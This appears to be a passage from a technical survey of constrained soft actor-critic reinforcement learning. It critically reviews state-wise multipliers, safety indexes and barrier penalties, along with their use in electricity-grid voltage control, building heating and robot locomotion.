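Ma and colleagues also derive a theorem that state-wise multipliers give at least as much reward as a single one. This seems to conflict with another theorem in the same paper, which is that if all starting states are feasible, every policy that meets the limit from each state also meets it on average. The state-wise problem therefore has fewer policies to choose from, so its best return can at most equal that of the average-constrained problem.

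#### What a growing multiplier reveals

Complementary slackness now applies to each state separately. In a feasible state, λ can settle at zero, or at a positive value if the policy is exactly at the limit there. In an infeasible state, every policy violates the constraint, so dual ascent raises λ without bound. For the braking car at 30 metres, each update adds at least 10η to λ under the Hamilton-Jacobi measure, whatever the policy does.

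A very large λ can therefore serve as a warning that a state is infeasible. On the Safety Gym tasks, Ma and colleagues treat values above 2 as infinite, a threshold they estimate from the relative sizes of the reward and cost gradients. In one test episode, λ exceeded 2 when moving blocks came close to the robot. The robot turned and waited. λ fell as the blocks moved away and was zero by the time the robot neared the goal.

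A high λ doesn't prove that a state is infeasible. λ can also be high because the policy hasn't yet learned to escape, because the cost critic overestimates the danger, or because the network has carried over a high value from a neighbouring state. Any threshold for λ also depends on the length of training, since λ keeps rising in an infeasible state.

### Safety indexes that rise before a violation

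The cost critic in feasible actor-critic learns about danger from violations, and a policy that has stopped committing them supplies no new ones. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, address this with safe set actor-critic. It replaces the collision signal with a safety index, which rises as the machine approaches danger:

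φ = σ + D_minⁿ − Dⁿ + k·v

D is the distance to the obstacle, D_min the required distance and v the closing speed. The designer sets the positive constants σ, n and k. Each action must then satisfy

φ(x′) < max(φ(x) − η, 0)

so a positive index has to fall by more than η per step, and an index at or below zero must end the step below zero. The idea is close to that of a control barrier function.

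A simplified index for the braking car, φ = k·v − D, shows why the constants matter. With k = 2, the index is zero at 20 m/s and 40 metres, which is exactly the stopping distance. But even full braking raises the index at first, because it lowers 2v by 10 per second while the gap shrinks by almost 20 metres per second. No action satisfies the constraint, although the car can stop in time. With k = 4, full braking keeps the index from rising at any speed up to 20 m/s, but the car must keep a gap of 80 metres at 20 m/s, twice its stopping distance. A valid index can be very conservative, and choosing one takes some knowledge of the brakes.

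Safe set actor-critic learns how each action changes the safety index φ, but doesn't learn the index itself. A network predicts φ(x′) − max(φ(x) − η, 0). This makes it a cost critic with a discount factor of zero, so its errors don't build up through repeated Bellman backups. A multiplier network sets how heavily a positive prediction is penalized in each state.

Ma and colleagues show that a policy satisfying the constraint in every state never causes a violation, provided the machine responds deterministically, starts in a safe state, and always has at least one allowed action. Their training algorithm is not guaranteed to produce such a policy. The actor's loss averages the predicted change over SAC's random actions, so a change of −0.3 for one action can offset a change of +0.1 for another. Their convergence proof assumes the critics have reached their true values, and even then guarantees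 only a local optimum.

On four Safety Gym tasks, the method had a few violations early in training and none after convergence. CPO and two single-multiplier methods kept causing a few violations even with a limit of zero, though some of them earned more reward by cutting through hazards. At a simulated road junction, about 0.5% of the method's steps still incurred a cost, which Ma and colleagues attribute to simulated cars that occasionally drove into the controlled car after it had stopped.

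#### Learning the index as well

Ma, Liu and colleagues also learn σ, n and k in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021). Their algorithm, FAC-SIS, caps λ. In states that have no allowed action, λ rises to the cap, and the algorithm then adjusts the index to reduce the remaining violations. The fixed form of the index is important because an index that rated every state as safe would have no violations.

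On Safety Gym tasks, an index based only on distance did worst, which supports including the closing speed. A hand-tuned index failed with larger obstacles, while the learned index reached nearly zero violations. The researchers also used Hamilton-Jacobi analysis to compute the safe region for one simple collision-avoidance task. The learned index classified only part of that region as safe, whereas the hand-tuned index classified some states as safe even though a collision was inevitable from them.

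The convergence proof for FAC-SIS assumes a fully trained critic. Ma and colleagues argue that a bounded critic error wouldn't prevent convergence, which may be true, but the error would change what the algorithm converges to. If the critic always underestimates the change in the index by 0.1, training can settle on a policy that violates the real constraint by 0.1.

### SAC-ALaM

Feasible actor-critic oscillates because it uses dual ascent, as its developers acknowledge. According to Zhang and colleagues, representing λ with a network makes the oscillation worse. Raising λ at a hazard also raises it in safe states nearby. When the policy changes, so does the training data, and the network can lose the penalties it learned for hazards that now appear less often. Their algorithm, SAC-ALaM, changes both the actor's loss and how the multiplier network learns.

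The actor's loss gains the quadratic penalty of the augmented Lagrangian, applied in each state separately. In effect, the actor then faces the price

max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

With λ = 1, ρ = 5 and F = 0.4, the weight on the constraint in the actor's loss is immediately 3. If the policy improves until F = 0.1, the weight drops to 1.5 without an update to the multiplier network.

#### Why gradient steps on the weights are not dual ascent

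Dual ascent should change λ in each state in proportion to F in that state. A gradient step changes the network's weights, and each weight affects λ in many states. For example, a network with a single weight w might output λ = w in state A and λ = 3w in state B. If F is 0.2 in A and 0 in B, dual ascent with a step size of 1 would raise λ by 0.2 in A and leave it unchanged in B. A gradient step of the same size adds 0.2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 0.2 to w, so λ rises by 0.2 in A but by 0.6 in B, where the policy already meets the constraint.

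SAC-ALaM first computes the value that λ should have in each state,

target = max(λ(x) + ρF(x), 0)

and then trains the network to match these targets by minimising the squared error. With ρ = 1 in the example, the targets are w + 0.2 in A and 3w in B. The best fit increases w by only 0.02, which raises λ by 0.02 in A and 0.06 in B. The total squared error is a tenth of what the gradient step produces, but A now gets far too small an increase. A larger network could fit both targets.

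The two methods are more alike than they appear, because wherever the target is positive, the network's initial error is −ρF and the first regression step has the same direction as ordinary gradient ascent. The benefit must come from the cutoff at zero and from later steps toward the same target, which can correct the excess in states such as B. SAC-ALaM takes five small steps after every 200 policy updates, so it probably moves only part of the way to each target.

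The algorithm also raises ρ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5, whenever the root-mean-square violation over states in the buffer exceeds 1/ρ. This average includes infeasible states, where no policy can lower F, so ρ may reach its maximum even with a good policy.

#### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge weakly to an optimal solution of the dual problem, and that every limit point of the sequence of policies is optimal and meets the constraint. Weak convergence here means that the average of λ over any fixed region converges, but λ in an individual state may not.

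The proof requires the networks to represent every function exactly and each policy update to find the exact minimum. It also assumes that the policy is deterministic, although SAC's is stochastic, and that an optimal multiplier exists. The return must be a concave function of the policy, and F must be a convex function of the policy.

Ordinary obstacle avoidance violates the convexity assumption. Steering left or right of an obstacle is safe, but taking the average of the two actions leads to a collision. Paternain and colleagues avoided a similar assumption for CMDPs by working with occupation measures. Zhang and colleagues say this approach is difficult to extend to infinitely many state-wise constraints, so they assume convexity.

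Critic error is a further problem. In SAC-ALaM, F is the discounted count of violations, which a critic estimates. To avoid excessive caution, Zhang and colleagues relax the constraint from F ≤ 0 to F ≤ 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the count can range from 0 to 100, so the tolerance is a thousandth of that range. If the critic outputs 0.15 for a perfectly safe state, λ for that state keeps rising. At ρ = 5, exact updates would add 0.25 each time, or 25 after 100 updates. SAC-ALaM uses the higher of two cost critics' estimates, which makes such overestimates more likely.

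#### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested SAC-ALaM on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 4 million steps per run. The robots ranged from a simple point to a four-legged ant. The researchers built the four competing Lagrangian methods on SAC too, which makes the comparison fairer than the one for feasible actor-critic.

SAC-Lagrangian and the older multiplier network oscillated strongly. PID control and an augmented Lagrangian with a single multiplier were steadier but often had lower returns. On the button-pressing tasks, SAC-Lagrangian had severe violations, while PID control and the older network produced policies too cautious to achieve high returns. SAC-ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost in the last tenth of training. This comparison rescales each task's results to the range between the worst and best methods, so it shows how the methods rank but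 not how often the robots entered hazards.

An ablation supports the regression step. When Zhang and colleagues kept the quadratic penalty but trained the multiplier network by gradient ascent, the oscillations came back, and both return and safety got worse.

They also mapped λ around obstacles at different speeds. With SAC-ALaM, λ rose around each obstacle as the robot's speed increased, in line with the longer braking distance. The older network gave a high λ almost everywhere at high speed. Inside the obstacles, SAC-ALaM's λ fell as speed increased, because a fast robot leaves sooner. An exact multiplier would be infinite there, since the robot is already violating the constraint. The map is therefore better read as a record of how much danger the critic has predicted than as a set of exact multipliers.

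### When no state is perfectly safe

A requirement to stay safe forever does not work when the machine or its surroundings behave randomly. If a robot has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps and a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000. Over unlimited time it is certain to fail from every state, so every state is infeasible and classifying states as feasible or infeasible is of no use.

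Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, measure instead how quickly the probability of staying safe declines. After many steps t, this probability is approximately proportional to

ψ(x)·νᵗ

Here ν is the long-run chance of surviving one more step, about 0.999 for the robot above, and is the same for all starting states. The function ψ(x) ranks the states, so a robot close to a ledge has a lower ψ than one far away. ν and ψ are the dominant eigenvalue and eigenfunction of the operator that updates survival probabilities from one step to the next. A network learns both from stored transitions, without the discount factor that can distort a Hamilton-Jacobi critic.

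The constraint requires ν to be at least some minimum close to 1. Since ν describes the policy as a whole, it doesn't directly guide the actor in a particular state. Jang and colleagues therefore use an equivalent local condition, which requires that from every state and action, the expected ψ at the next step be at least the minimum ν times the current ψ. They add this condition to SAC with a multiplier that depends on both the state and the action, making it more detailed than SAC-ALaM's multiplier.

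Jang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, including one in which an ant had to run without dropping a ball from a plate on its back. Across four seeds, the method balanced reward and time before failure better than plain SAC and two other safe-learning methods. One used Lagrange multipliers with a learned reachability function, and the other used no multipliers. Since the methods also differ in their safety critics, the result doesn't show how much the detailed multiplier contributed. They acknowledge that the critic can overestimate safety while the policy is still changing, and that it needs examples of failure to learn from.

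## Use in electricity networks and energy systems, 2020 to 2026

Electricity networks suit constrained SAC because utilities have plenty of measurements but often lack an accurate model. They usually calculate a line's electrical properties from the type and length of its wire, and the results can contain large errors. Constrained SAC doesn't need a model, and because it is off-policy, it can reuse past measurements. Voltage limits are also easy to express as constraints, because a meter shows whether a voltage is out of range and by how much.

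Networks are also a hard test because they have many devices, often with discrete settings. The number of possible combinations was already a difficulty on the 123-bus feeder that Wang and colleagues used. Violations can also damage equipment or cut off customers, so a utility can't let an untrained policy experiment freely. The main studies since Wang and colleagues' work have all used simulation, without hardware in the loop or a live network.

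### Local control of many inverters

Most of the later voltage studies avoid discrete settings by controlling inverters instead of transformer taps and capacitor banks. Inverters connect solar panels to the grid and can also supply or absorb reactive power, which delivers no net energy but raises or lowers the voltage nearby. An inverter with rating S that is delivering active power P can choose any reactive power Q within

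|Q| ≤ √(S² − P²)

A 2 MVA inverter delivering 1.5 MW can supply or absorb up to 1.32 Mvar of reactive power. The controller scales the policy's output to this range, so the policy can't exceed the inverter's limit, and training needs a constraint only on the voltages.

*Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inverter-based Volt-VAR Control* (Liu and Wu, 2020) divides a feeder into areas and gives each its own SAC policy. Each policy takes as input the power and voltage at every bus in its area and the power flowing out of the area. It sets the reactive power of the local inverters and static VAR compensators, which are devices built to control reactive power. All policies share one reward, the negative of the whole feeder's power loss.

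Each area's cost is the sum of the squared amounts by which its voltages fall outside the permitted range, plus a weight times the same sum for the whole feeder. Each area has its own learned multiplier λ. The cost limit is zero, so λ can again rise but hardly fall.

If each area's policy were trained separately, its environment would seem to change whenever another area's policy changed. The critics therefore receive the measurements and actions of all areas, which is possible because training takes place at a control centre. The policies run locally and need no communication with one another.

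Communication with the control centre is slow, so in the simulation the areas upload data and receive new policies only every eighth step. Each area adds random exploration only to the actions it uploads, and otherwise uses the policy's mean action. A single central policy, by comparison, can act only every eighth step. Each table cell gives the power loss in megawatts, then the voltage cost in ten-thousandths, for the last training episode.

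| Method | 33 buses | 141 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent constrained SAC | 0.188, 2.2 | 0.372, 28.4 |
| Central constrained SAC | 0.327, 3.2 | 0.773, 72.4 |
| Multi-agent DDPG, fixed penalty | 0.368, 6.3 | 1.10, 46.5 |
| Optimiser, approximate model | 0.806, 42.9 | 1.30, 829 |
| Optimiser, exact model | 0.098, 0.1 | 0.164, 0 |

The local policies did better than the central one because they could act more often. In a test without communication delays or exploration noise, the central policy lost 13% to 14% less power than the local ones. Both types of policy did far better than the optimiser with an approximate model. But the local policies still lost about twice as much power as the optimiser with the exact model, so Liu and Wu overstate the result when they use the phrase "closely approach".

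The policies also missed the cost limit of zero. On the 141-bus feeder, the remaining cost equals that of 28 buses out of range by 1% of nominal voltage at every step. Squaring the violations makes the costs so small that λ may have had little effect. One bus out of range by 1% adds only 0.0001 to the cost, so λ would have to reach 1,000 for that violation to count as much as 0.1 MW of losses. At the published step size of 0.001 and the costs in the table, λ would need millions of updates to reach that value, unless the code rescales the cost. Liu and Wu credit the advantage over multi-agent DDPG mainly to SAC's stochastic policies, and they did not test their method without a multiplier.

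On a 37-bus feeder with three unbalanced phases, the method again had lower losses and violations than the central version. But the cost in that test uses the average voltage of the three phases, which can be within limits when one phase is not. If the phases are at 1.08, 0.98 and 0.98 times nominal voltage, the average is about 1.01, even though the first is well above a typical limit of 1.05.

### Inaccurate models and missing measurements

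A policy that starts learning on a live feeder causes most of its constraint violations at the beginning. It can first be trained in a simulator with an approximate model, as in the safety pre-training of robots. *Two-stage Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-VAR Control* (Liu and Wu, 2020) uses a simulator rather than historical data because utilities keep changing the layout of their networks, so old data may not match the current feeder.

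During this first stage, a second SAC policy acts as an adversary. It changes the resistance and reactance of the simulated lines, within a set range, to make the main policy perform as badly as possible. The two policies share a critic because whatever one gains, the other loses. The main policy then continues learning with ordinary SAC on the "real" feeder, which is also a simulation.

In this method, the state is the power and voltage at every bus and the time, and the action sets the reactive power of all inverters and compensators. The reward is the negative of the power loss, minus a fixed weight times the squared voltage violations. There is no cost limit or multiplier for voltage. The table gives the loss in megawatts and the violations in ten-thousandths at the start of the second stage. Results for the learned policies are averaged over five seeds.

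| Method | 33 buses | 69 buses |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without pre-training | 2.39, 35.8 | 1.72, 17.4 |
| SAC with pre-training | 0.808, 18.1 | 0.384, 3.4 |
| Pre-training against an adversary | 0.693, 11.0 | 0.415, 0.7 |
| Optimiser, inaccurate model | 0.921, 21.9 | 0.311, 11.8 |
| Optimiser, exact model | 0.649, 0 | 0.348, 0 |

Ordinary pre-training accounted for most of the reduction in power losses. Adding the adversary cut voltage violations by another 39% on the smaller feeder and 79% on the larger one, but raised losses on the larger feeder by 8%. On that feeder, the optimiser with an inaccurate model had lower losses than the exact solution, but only because it broke the voltage limits. Low losses are therefore evidence of good control only if violations are also low.

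The case for learning over optimisation depends on how inaccurate the optimiser's model is, and the researchers chose the size of that error. On 33-bus feeders, the approximate model raised the optimiser's losses to 7.4 times the optimum in the multi-agent study, but only to 1.4 times in the two-stage study. Neither comparison included an optimiser that corrects its model using the measurements the learner receives, though a utility would probably try that first.

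#### Control with few sensors

Many feeders have meters at only a few buses, so the controller can't calculate the total power loss or check every voltage. Liu, Guo and Xu (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control*, get around the first problem with an energy balance:

power from the substation = customer load − local generation + losses

Adjusting reactive power doesn't change the load or the local generation, so any setting that lowers the power drawn from the substation must do so by reducing losses. The reward is the drop in substation power after the action. In the setup with the fewest sensors, the policy receives only this power and the voltages at buses with inverters or compensators.

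A separate critic predicts the voltage penalty, which is 50 times the total amount by which the measured voltages are out of range. The same readings can come from different loads elsewhere on the feeder, so an action that is usually safe may sometimes cause a violation. The critic therefore predicts a pessimistic quantile of the penalty, which only about one outcome in five exceeds, instead of the average. Both critics predict only the next step, because an inverter's present setting doesn't restrict its later ones.

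This method has no cost limit or learned multiplier either. In effect, Liu and colleagues recommend doing dual ascent by hand. They suggest raising the weight if violations don't fall almost to zero early in training, and lowering it slightly if more than 5% to 10% of the later 1,000-step episodes have no violations.

The tests used feeders with 33, 69 and 118 buses, with as few as 4, 6 and 11 measurements respectively. Liu and colleagues give the results as graphs rather than numbers. Even with the fewest measurements, losses and violations came close to those of ordinary SAC with complete measurements. The pessimistic critic reduced violations considerably and raised losses slightly. Buses without a sensor had somewhat more violations than those with one, but far fewer than they had without control.

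An optimiser with the exact model and complete measurements did best, with no violations at the measured buses. Liu and colleagues argue that a trained network can decide faster than such a solver, but they don't compare computing times. Their method also doesn't cover feeders with storage, tap changers or capacitor banks, where large optimisation problems become slow to solve and where Wang and colleagues had found the clearest speed advantage.

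### Learned multipliers with little effect

*Augmented Lagrangian-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Distribution System Volt/VAR Control* (Chen, 2024) formulates the problem as an explicit constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The state is the power and voltage at every bus, and the action sets the reactive power of the inverters and compensators. The reward is the negative of the power loss, and the cost is the total amount by which voltages fall outside 0.95 to 1.05 times nominal. Chen uses a learned multiplier λ that starts at zero and adds a quadratic penalty meant to steady it. Chen doesn't give a number for the cost limit.

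Chen trained the policies on 200 days of grid data at 15-minute intervals, with three seeds, and tested them on ten other days. The table gives the loss in megawatts, then the voltage violation as a fraction of nominal voltage.

| Method | 33 buses | 69 buses |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with augmented Lagrangian | 0.0426, 0.0003 | 0.0501, 0.0004 |
| SAC, fixed penalty of 5 | 0.0802, 0.0033 | 0.1219, 0.0098 |
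| SAC, fixed penalty of 0.5 | 0.0661, 0.0174 | 0.1480, 0.0226 |
| Optimiser, exact model | 0.0439, 0 | 0.0343, 0 |

On the smaller feeder, the new method's losses were slightly lower than the optimiser's, which is possible because it allowed small violations. On the larger feeder, its losses were 46% higher than the optimiser's. Chen also tested a version with ten separate policies on a 118-bus feeder, each receiving measurements only from its own bus. Losses were 0.2374 MW, with a violation of 0.0007.

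The large advantage over fixed penalties probably has little to do with the multiplier. On the 33-bus feeder, SAC with a penalty of 5 ended with a loss plus penalty of 0.097, the quantity it was trained to minimize, while the policy trained with the augmented Lagrangian scores 0.044 on the same measure. Chen tried only two penalty weights, and on the 69-bus feeder the lower one even led to higher losses as well as more violations. Both results suggest that the fixed-penalty policies had not finished learning and that a better weight alone would not have fixed this.

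The quadratic penalty can't explain the advantage either. Its strength equals the step size of λ, which is 0.00001, so even a discounted total violation of 1 would add a penalty of only 0.000005. The printed equations also add this term to an objective that the policy maximises, which would reward violations. The low violations in the results suggest that the code doesn't contain this error.

#### Demand response and a multiplier without memory

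*Demand response* means paying or requiring customers to use less electricity at certain times. *Coordinated Volt/VAR Control in Distribution Networks Considering Demand Response* (2025) adds demand response to a 33-bus feeder with three compensators, three solar installations and one customer whose load the controller can reduce. The state contains the time, the loads and the solar output. The action sets the reactive power of the compensators and solar inverters and the amount of load to cut. The reward is the negative of the power loss, and the cost measures voltage violations.

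The paper describes its algorithm as primal-dual SAC, but it replaces dual ascent with the rule

λ ← the largest predicted cost in the batch

This multiplier doesn't depend on earlier violations, and the rule for setting it doesn't include the cost limit. If the largest predicted violation is 0.02, λ is 0.02 and the penalty for that action is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Halving the violation cuts the penalty to a quarter. In control terms, λ has a proportional part but no integral part, so it falls to zero when the predicted violations do.

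On the single day used for testing, the new method kept every voltage above the lower limit of 0.95, while SAC with and without a fixed penalty let some buses fall below it. The study did not compare the method with an optimiser. The reward counts only power losses, so it includes no penalty for cutting a customer's load. Less load usually means lower losses and higher voltages, so the reward favours cutting as much as possible at almost any hour. A fairer test would penalise the lost supply.

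### Switching lines in a transmission grid

Operators of high-voltage grids can relieve an overloaded line by switching other lines on or off, or by changing how lines connect inside a substation. These choices are discrete and can reroute power across the whole grid. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, use a large language model to help SAC find good switching actions. They tested the method on two grids from Grid2Op, a simulator for this kind of problem. One grid has 36 buses and about 60,000 possible switching actions, and the other has 118 buses and about 70,000.

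The state describes voltages, line flows and loads. The reward favours efficient generation that stays close to schedule. The cost is a weighted sum of the share of buses with out-of-range voltages and the share of overloaded lines.

Every 200 training steps, the language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, receives stored transitions with low rewards and proposes different switching actions. The simulator runs each valid proposal, and the algorithm stores the result next to the original transition. SAC can learn from these examples because it is off-policy. A bad proposal does no harm outside the simulator, and the finished controller doesn't need the language model.

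Each cell in the table gives the number of five-minute steps before the grid failed, then the percentage of steps with an overloaded line and the percentage with a voltage violation.

| Method | 36 buses | 118 buses |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 518, 2.5%, 7.1% | 92, 1.0%, 4.3% |
| SAC with a physics-based helper | 514, 0.5%, 4.0% | 69, 0.9%, 5.0% |
| Earlier language-model method (ACE) | 619, 1.4%, 2.5% | 190, 0.8%, 6.8% |
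| ACE with a cost critic | 684, 1.5%, 3.7% | 271, 0.5%, 3.1% |
| Full method | 1,028, 0.8%, 1.4% | 357, 0.4%, 1.7% |

The full method kept both grids running longest, but the larger one still ran for only about 30 hours on average. The physics-based helper, which simulates a few plausible corrections one step ahead, had the fewest overloads on the smaller grid. The 1,028 steps reported for that grid are hard to interpret, since Zhang and colleagues describe the test episodes as 864 steps long. They don't report energy losses or compare the method with an optimiser.

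Their algorithm does have a multiplier, but it affects only how much weight the shared network gives to training the cost critic. The policy's own safety term has a fixed weight β:

β × max(0, Q_c − 1)

The cost critic's output always lies between 0 and 1, so this term is always zero. The multiplier never changes, because its update uses the same threshold of 1. As published, the method therefore places no cost limit on the policy. The range is also too narrow for a discounted total, since with γ = 0.99 a steady cost of 0.01 per step adds up to 1.

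This fits some of the results. Adding the cost critic to ACE made both kinds of violation more common on the smaller grid. It made them rarer on the larger one, perhaps because predicting costs helped the shared network learn, or by chance. The examples from the language model seem to account for most of the full method's improvement, but they raised training time from about 5 hours to 35 and GPU memory from 16 to 80 gigabytes.

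### A common benchmark and building heating

Each of these studies uses its own feeders, devices and measure of violations, so their results can't be compared to find the best method. *PowerZooJax* (2026) provides a common set of simulated power-system tasks. On its distribution-network task, plain SAC reduced energy losses by 21% compared with no control, and PPO reduced them by 34%. SAC left an average of 0.055 buses per step out of voltage range, compared with 0.0003 for PPO and 0.207 without control.

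The benchmark also tested PPO with a learned multiplier. This version had higher losses than plain SAC in every paired episode, and more episodes with many violations than plain PPO. An algorithm that learns the task well may therefore violate a limit less often than one that has a multiplier but learns poorly. None of the four learned methods was SAC-Lagrangian, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a multiplier would have helped SAC.

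In buildings, the limit is usually a comfortable temperature range, and the reward is for using less energy. Buildings warm and cool slowly, and their existing controllers can supply training data. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) filled SAC's replay buffer with 1,440 transitions from a fixed heating schedule before training began. The policy then ran the heating in a building simulator for $37.18 a day with no comfort violations.

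That policy used fixed weights of 0.2 for comfort and 0.4 each for energy and carbon emissions, with no multiplier. The comfort term counted only the hours when people were in the building, so the policy could save energy at night. If a fixed weight already gives zero violations, a learned multiplier can only help by reducing energy use or emissions while keeping the building just as comfortable.

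Fixed weights don't always produce the same balance. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) trained SAC and PPO in simulation to save energy while keeping several rooms comfortable. SAC mainly saved energy, cutting use by 27.6%, while PPO mainly improved comfort, cutting violations by 67% compared with a rule-based controller. The researchers then checked mathematically that the trained PPO policy would keep temperatures within their limits, and found a margin of 2°C, but they did not certify the SAC policy.

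## Use in robots and vehicles, 2020 to 2026

Several robot and vehicle studies, unlike the grid studies, ran their policies on real machines. In most of them, the policy had learned entirely in a simulator, where falls and crashes do no damage. Only a few groups trained constrained SAC on the machine itself, as Ha and colleagues had done with the Minitaur.

### Learning on the machine

In *Meta SAC-Lag* (2024), Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues trained a Kinova Gen3 robot arm to carry a mug of coffee to another cup and pour it out. The policy sets the mug's velocity in three directions and how fast it tilts. An episode ends if the arm hits something or spills coffee. The arm learned the task in the real world, and the researchers trained further policies on a simulated copy of the task for comparison.

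Like the critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, theirs estimates the chance of a future failure. Its discount factor is only 0.6, so a failure that is certain to happen five steps later counts as just 0.08. SAC-Lagrangian needs a limit ε on this number, and an engineer who knows how many spills are acceptable still can't easily say what ε should be. Meta SAC-Lag learns ε during training. In each round, the algorithm takes four steps:

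1. It updates the multiplier λ by dual ascent, using the current ε.
2. It updates the actor, using the new λ.
3. On a fresh batch of data, it works out how a slightly different ε would have changed the actor's update, and adjusts ε accordingly.
4. It adjusts SAC's temperature α in a similar way, to get the most reward minus priced cost from the starting states.

The derivative in step 3 is a meta-gradient, the slope of a learning step's result with respect to one of the algorithm's own settings. According to the derivation in the paper's appendix, the change in ε is proportional to

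−∇Q_c · (∇Q_r − λ∇Q_c)

Ignoring entropy, the bracket is the direction in which the actor moves, so ε falls when the actor's update raises the predicted cost and rises when the update lowers it. Suppose moving faster adds 3 to the future reward and 1 to the future cost. At λ = 2 the actor speeds up, so ε falls and λ grows more quickly. At λ = 4 the actor slows down and ε rises again. This is a bit like the derivative term in PID control, which also responds to a rising cost.

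The drawback of this convenience is that the operator no longer sets the limit. If a factory can accept a spill in 1% of pours, the rule does not adjust ε toward that figure. Some tuning also remains, since the researchers set the starting value of λ by hand for each simulated task, from 10 to 1,000.

They compared the method with SAC-Lagrangian on five simulated tasks, using a fixed ε that they had tuned for SAC-Lagrangian. Each cell gives the return, then the share of training episodes that ended in a violation.

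| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | Meta SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 956, 42% | 813, 49% |
| Closing a drawer, avoiding a marked area | 2.2, 69% | 63.1, 20% |
| Car circling between two walls | 11.7, 10% | 13.8, 31% |
| Pushing a box without toppling it | −6.6, 66% | 7.5, 0.4% |
| Turning an egg without dropping or crushing it | 128.7, 21% | 115.4, 11% |

Learning the threshold reduced violations on three tasks and increased them on two. The box task results overstate the benefit of learning the threshold, because a variant of reward constrained policy optimization with a fixed threshold scored 7.6 on that task, with violations in 0.7% of episodes.

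On the real arm, the reward depended only on the mug's distance from the goal and, once it was close, on its tilt, with no term for smooth motion. In the comparison of settings, the spillage constraint led to less jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration), while explicit reward terms for smoothness and spills raised the success rate. The policy trained on the real arm did almost as well as those trained in the simulator. Honari and colleagues attribute the slight shortfall to sensor noise, saturated controls and wear. They do not report how often the arm spilled or collided during learning, which would help anyone planning to train on a more expensive machine.

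*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) uses a second policy to protect a four-legged robot, much as Recovery RL does. The second policy takes over when the learning policy violates a safety constraint, and returns control once it predicts no further violations. The tests, in simulation and on a real robot, included balancing on two legs.

### A barrier in place of the multiplier

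In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced SAC-Lagrangian's Lagrange multiplier with a penalty in the actor's loss that depends only on the current cost estimate. Their algorithm, CSAC-LB, keeps the cost critics. They trained the policy entirely in simulation and then ran it on a robot.

The idea comes from the log barrier, an older optimisation tool. With x = Q_c − d, the plain version is

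ψ(x) = −(1/μ)·log(−x)

where μ is a constant. Below the limit x is negative, and the penalty grows without bound as x approaches zero. Above the limit the formula breaks down, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. An untrained actor may well start out over the limit, and a gradient step can carry a trained one across it. Capping the penalty at some large number avoids the error but makes the penalty flat, so the actor gets no signal telling it which way to go back.

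The smoothed version replaces the steepest part of the curve with a straight line:

ψ̃(x) = −(1/μ)·log(−x) if x ≤ −1/μ²

ψ̃(x) = μx − (1/μ)·log(1/μ²) + 1/μ otherwise

The two pieces have the same value and the same slope, μ, where they meet. CSAC-LB applies this function to max(0, Q_c − d) − 1, so a policy within the limit incurs no penalty. The experiments used μ = 2, which gives these values. The last column is the weight on each additional unit of cost, which corresponds to λ in SAC-Lagrangian.

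| Estimated cost above the limit | Penalty | Weight on further cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 5 | 9.19 | 2 |

The weight depends only on the critic's current estimate, so it can't overshoot as λ does when it adds up past violations. Under strong violations, the penalty grows linearly by the paper's formula, not exponentially as Zhang and colleagues write, and its weight never exceeds μ. If an extra unit of cost always brings 5 units of reward, a penalty with μ = 2 is too small to keep the policy within the limit. They also state, without printing the proof, that the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one, but this can't be true for every μ. The designer still has to choose μ to suit the scale of the reward, and Zhang and colleagues name automatic adjustment of μ as future work.

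One study compared CSAC-LB with SAC-Lagrangian, worst-case SAC and plain SAC with a fixed penalty, using five seeds per method. On a Safety Gym task, where a point robot drives to a goal among obstacles, plain SAC and worst-case SAC stayed near the start. SAC-Lagrangian learned the task but got worse later in training. Because violations had become rare, the Lagrange multiplier λ fell almost to zero in many runs, and the policy became less safe. CSAC-LB learned the task and maintained its performance.

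The second task used a simulated Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot. It had to save energy while keeping its speed within 20% of a target, either 0.375 or 0.9 m/s. At the lower speed, the robot learned to walk with CSAC-LB, plain SAC and worst-case SAC. At the higher speed, it succeeded only with CSAC-LB, by switching to a gallop. With plain SAC it lunged forward and fell, and some runs of worst-case SAC crashed with numerical errors.

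SAC-Lagrangian learned to stand still at both target speeds. This policy breaks the speed constraint at every step, although the researchers call it conservative. With a target of 0.375 m/s, standing still incurs a constraint cost of 0.3 per step, or 30 as a discounted sum. Unless the limit was very loose, the multiplier λ should have kept rising until the robot moved. The result suggests a badly set multiplier rather than a general weakness of the method. All the algorithms shared one set of hyperparameters.

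Only the CSAC-LB policy could walk on the real A1. SAC-Lagrangian hadn't learned to walk in simulation either, which makes the result less decisive. The simulator had modelled the robot's rubber feet badly, so the CSAC-LB policy pushed off with too little force and the robot accelerated poorly when it tried to leap forward. Without measured speeds from the robot, it is unclear whether the policy met its speed constraint outside the simulator.

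Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published a journal version under the same title. It emphasises using the higher of two cost critics' estimates, as Wang and colleagues had done on the feeders. This matters more for CSAC-LB than for versions of SAC-Lagrangian that set λ from measured episode costs, because CSAC-LB's penalty depends only on the critics' estimates.

### Emergency steering on a slippery road

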